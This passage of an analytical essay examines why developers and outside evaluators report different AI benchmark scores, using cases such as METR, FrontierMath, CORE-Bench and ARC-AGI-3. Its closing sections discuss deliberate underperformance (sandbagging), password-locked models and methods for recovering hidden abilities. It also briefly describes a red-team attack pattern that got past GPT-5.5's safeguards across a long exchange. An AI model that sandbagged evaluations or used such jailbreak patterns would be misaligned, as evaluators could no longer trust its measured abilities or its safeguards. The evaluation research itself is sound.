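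An outside team that lacks one part of access can't make up for it very well with another. A developer that offers fine-tuning for only one week has offered little, because preparing the training data could take most of the week.

### OpenAI's work and METR's on the same model

Researchers could measure what a published guideline contributes by giving some teams a model, a fixed amount of time and the guideline, giving other teams the same model and time without the guideline, and comparing both groups with the developer on tasks that nobody had used for tuning. None of the comparisons below has that design. The outside teams had long experience of testing models, used a developer's software, or had help from its staff, so the comparisons don't show what those teams would have achieved with a written guideline alone.

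The study that most directly compares a developer's improvements with an outsider's dates from 2024 and covers models that are no longer current. METR (formerly ARC Evals) tested a series of agents on 195 tasks, including repairing servers, building small web services and answering hard science questions. The first model tested, a raw version of GPT-4 trained to predict text but not yet trained as an assistant, solved 5% of the tasks in a simple harness. OpenAI's June 2023 release of GPT-4 solved 30% in the same kind of harness.

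METR then raised the score from 30% to 38%. It rewrote the prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the agent proposed eight possible actions at every step, and another model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best.

METR calculated that OpenAI's post-training had added 26 points and that METR's own work had added 8, which was not statistically significant. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 made about as much difference as OpenAI's post-training.

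The study used the same underlying model and tasks throughout, with a budget of 500,000 tokens, which was large enough that scores had stopped rising. But it can't show that OpenAI's staff were better at elicitation, because OpenAI could retrain the whole model, while METR had only OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. METR also started from the point OpenAI had already reached, where further gains may be harder to find, and it had spent just a day or two on prompts for the raw model. It selected some groups of tasks partly because an agent had succeeded on a few of them, which could exaggerate the differences between agents.

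The result suggests that an outside team that receives a model too early in its training can't expect to make up the difference with prompts and tools. Teams that borrow a harness may also get weaker results. When METR ran two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, with the same GPT-4 model, both did noticeably worse than METR's own simple agent.

### Why the FrontierMath gap is hard to interpret

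People who doubt developers' figures often bring up o3's score on FrontierMath. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, a figure repeated in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch, which created the benchmark, tested o3 after its release and got about 10%, according to TechRepublic's April 2025 article *OpenAI’s o3*.

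Epoch's score was 15 points lower than OpenAI's, and less than half as high. The gap may not be due only to elicitation, because OpenAI had released a different model from the one it announced, with less computation to work with, and the set of problems had also changed. Nobody outside OpenAI could say how much each difference contributed.

The same difficulty arises with o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, for which OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch measured 11%. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch's possible explanations: OpenAI may have had a more powerful internal harness or used more computation, or Epoch may have tested on a different set of problems. Epoch added, "We lack full insight into their methods." The difference is an elicitation gap if the harness caused it, but not if the set of problems did.

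Another possibility is that OpenAI fitted its harness to the benchmark's problems. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, and it had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. It had agreed verbally not to train on them, but people who can study a set of problems can fit a harness to it without any training. A separate test set is supposed to prevent this. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but two percentages aren't enough to rule it out.

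Both figures also came from a faulty test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12 more (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). Epoch now publishes its full prompt, its tools and its limit of one million tokens per problem, so another team could repeat Epoch's side of the comparison. The same details of OpenAI's 2024 runs would have let someone work out which explanation was right.

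### CORE-Bench with two harnesses

The evidence from CORE-Bench is cleaner, because the model did not change. In this benchmark, an agent receives the code and data from a scientific paper and has to reproduce particular results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project at Princeton University, runs it with a standard harness called CORE-Agent to compare models from different companies. In late 2025, HAL reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 42%.

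Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then told HAL that the model did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. HAL checked his results over three days and published them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, which also gives figures for three older models.

| Model | HAL's CORE-Agent | Anthropic's Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
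| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

For Opus 4.5, the better result was also cheaper. HAL's results pages *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* list the cost of the run as about $87 with Claude Code and $169 with CORE-Agent, so the outsiders' weaker result with CORE-Agent was not simply due to spending too little on tokens.

With Opus 4.1, however, the outsiders' harness beat the developer's. The percentages are consistent with a set of 45 tasks, so the lead is about four tasks and could be partly luck. HAL was unsure what caused the pattern. Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

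Models may be tuned to particular harnesses, and HAL concluded from this possibility that a developer can train a model and its harness to fit each other, whereas an outsider can only adjust the harness. If models are tuned this way, part of the developer's advantage is in the model's weights and appears only with the right software, so nobody could write it down as know-how.

A rule to use the developer's own product, like OpenAI's request for a baseline in Codex, would have helped close this gap for three of these four models and lowered the score of the other. By following METR's 2024 rule to run several versions and keep the best, a team would have gotten the higher score every time, provided it thought to include Claude Code, but it would have had to run everything at least twice.

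The harness explains the rise from 42% to 78%, and changes to the grading explain the further rise to 95%. Carlini had also noticed that the automatic grader rejected some correct answers. In some of these cases, the model had solved the task in a legitimate way that HAL had not anticipated. HAL checked and accepted the model's answers on eight tasks, and removed one task that had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online. Few of these faults were visible when the best agents scored around 20%, because an agent that fails at the first step never produces a correct answer for the grader to reject.

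The episode also shows that a decision can depend on such details. HAL had planned to open a second, private set of papers for testing once an agent passed 80%. No model came close to that score with CORE-Agent. Opus 4.5 fell just short with Claude Code under the old grading, and passed 80% only under the corrected grading.

### Know-how that arrives as software

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, comes nearest to isolating a single ingredient, because it reports results for the same model on the same private games with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter also kept Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and used OpenAI's compaction to handle long conversations.

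| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings, but the gap between the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter looks similar at any single setting. At maximum effort it is 36 points. Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

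In the Standard harness, Astra did worse with low reasoning effort than with none. ARC Prize doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that the harness keeps a model's notes but discards its hidden reasoning after every move, so Astra kept more of its thinking when it had to do it all in notes.

The testers, model and games were all the same, so neither the outsiders' general skill nor the model version can explain the gap. Spending can't explain it either, since the runs with the Provider Adapter cost less at every setting. That leaves two features bundled together, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

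ARC Prize had left these features out to keep comparisons fair, and it believes that a future general AI should manage without them. It now reports both figures. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had played in the standard harness. The Next Web had made the same mistake in its own coverage.

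The order of events suggests that written advice helped, but does not prove it. In July 2026, when OpenAI explained Sol's low score, it told developers to keep the model's reasoning, turn on compaction and use its newer interface. OpenAI also said it had been surprised before by low scores from testers whose harness discarded the reasoning. About five weeks later, ARC Prize published results from a harness that kept the reasoning and used compaction.

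But the advice contained very little of the know-how. OpenAI's service stores the reasoning and writes the summaries, and a tester only has to request them. If OpenAI had only described compaction in an essay, ARC Prize would have had to build its own version, and it could not have kept the reasoning, which it can't read. The case suggests that developers can pass some know-how to outsiders as software, but it doesn't show what good written advice would have achieved alone.

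With the developer's features in place, OpenAI's and ARC Prize's figures nearly agree. OpenAI announced 99.99%, and ARC Prize measured 99.9%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found that an earlier draft had given 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's figure for maximum effort. OpenAI told Fortune that such adjustments before publication are normal. ARC Prize reproduced the score using OpenAI's own method of managing memory, so the agreement is little evidence of what an independent setup would find.

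### Where outsiders keep up

Outside teams routinely match developers' results on simple tests. Epoch AI compared published GPQA-Diamond scores with its own for eight leading models, each from a different company, including GPT-5, Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The published scores ranged from 2.7 points below Epoch's to 2.8 points above, and no difference was statistically significant. Developers had reported seven of the eight published scores themselves, and those seven averaged 1.1 points above Epoch's, a difference well within what chance could produce.

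Epoch wanted to find out whether developers exaggerate their results. Its finding is weaker evidence about elicitation than it looks. The standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so Epoch could easily have missed a real gap of 4 points for any one model. GPQA-Diamond also needs little elicitation, because a model just reads a question and picks one of four answers, without using tools or managing a long record. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but it saw the same spread when it repeated a single setup.

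Older models were more sensitive to evaluation settings. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got 55%, plus or minus about 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the gap to different settings but couldn't identify them, because evaluators often don't report their prompt and temperature.

Outsiders can also catch up on harder tests by improving their own methods. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded the harness, the computer environments and the token limits for its version of SWE-bench Verified and retested key models. Performance rose significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch's earlier setup had therefore understated what at least some of those models could do.

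An outside tester may know a developer's recommendation and still reasonably decide that comparability matters more than the few extra points this sort of improvement would bring. Epoch's documentation lists Chat Completions as its interface for OpenAI's models, although OpenAI now advises developers to move away from it. (The documentation may be older than the advice.) Epoch notes elsewhere that Chat Completions makes it easy to test many companies' models in the same way.

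Government institutes test some models before release, but under conditions that make it hard to tell whether their results match the developer's. The UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. If a team finds nothing alarming in a week and the developer found nothing alarming in two months, their results agree only in that both support the same decision. A score lower than the developer's would be just as ambiguous, because the institute could have lacked either skill or time.

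The institute's work on safeguards reflects better on outside teams. When it evaluated GPT-5.5, its experts found a single attack pattern that got the model to produce forbidden material for every kind of malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. They devised the attack themselves, but used OpenAI's Codex to build a harness that reapplied the pattern at each turn of a long exchange. OpenAI cites this as an example of how strong a safeguard test should be. But the finding concerns how well the safeguards held, and doesn't include a score from the developer's own team for comparison.

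Outside teams do about as well as developers on tests that leave little room for elicitation. The large gaps appear with agents, where the harness and the model's memory matter. There are too few cases to be confident about how common those gaps are, and the published cases may overstate it, because people have more reason to write about a score that doubled than one that stayed the same.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

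In all of these comparisons, nobody knows the model's true limit, even if an outside team matches the developer. Researchers avoid this problem by using password-locked models, whose true ability they know because they hid it themselves.

It is then possible to say how much of the hidden ability a method recovered. Suppose a model scores 70% with the password and 20% without it, and a team that doesn't have the password gets it to 60%. The team has recovered

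(60 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 0.8

or 80% of what was hidden. With an ordinary model there is no 70% to put in the formula.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compares three ways of recovering a model's hidden ability: prompting, fine-tuning, and steering, which adds a pattern to the model's internal activity as it runs. The researchers tried these on standard password-locked models and on a tougher kind they built using circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal activity that would lead to a good answer.

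On multiple-choice questions, prompting could recover the real ability of both kinds of model, but steering could not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the tougher models. Combinations of methods did better than single ones. The researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever testers have the access it requires.

The 2026 guidance for outside evaluators does not match that recommendation, because it leaves out fine-tuning, the only method that worked in the hardest case. Fine-tuning also requires AL2 access on the scale from Charnock and colleagues. A team with AL1 access could follow every instruction about prompts, run the model for a month and never find an ability hidden in this way.

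The contrast between the two tasks seems plausible. A multiple-choice question requires only one correct letter, so a prompt may need to restore only a fraction of the model's normal functioning, whereas a program has to be correct throughout. Most of the dangerous tasks that evaluators worry about are more like writing a program than answering a multiple-choice question.

But hidden abilities of this kind are a poor model of most under-elicitation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3 because it kept losing its memory, not because it had been trained to hold back. Fine-tuning on game moves would not have given it a reliable record of what it had already tried, and fine-tuning would not have fixed HAL's grader or the memory limits on Anthropic's computers either. In those cases, the ability was available as soon as somebody changed the software around the model.

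A password-locked model resembles a model that refuses, or one that deliberately does badly in tests. The model has the full ability but a learned habit blocks it, so removing the habit restores all of the ability at once. The resemblance is limited because the researchers know that the locked model has a hidden ability and which tasks it affects, while an evaluator of a new model knows neither.

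More intrusive methods might be better at detecting deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). Charnock and colleagues cite research on open-weight models in which full access to a model's internals was the most useful way to find harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging. They report that no outside evaluator has tried full access on a closed model, so whether it would help there is unknown.

Locked models could still provide the missing test of written guidance. An organisation could hide an ability in some of a set of models, then give the whole set to teams that had never worked with them. Only some teams would also get a published guideline. Because the organisers would know what each model could do, they could measure how much the guideline helped without asking any developer for its best score. They could also test for ordinary under-elicitation by planting other obstacles, such as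 a harness that loses earlier context or a grader that rejects correct answers, and checking which teams noticed.
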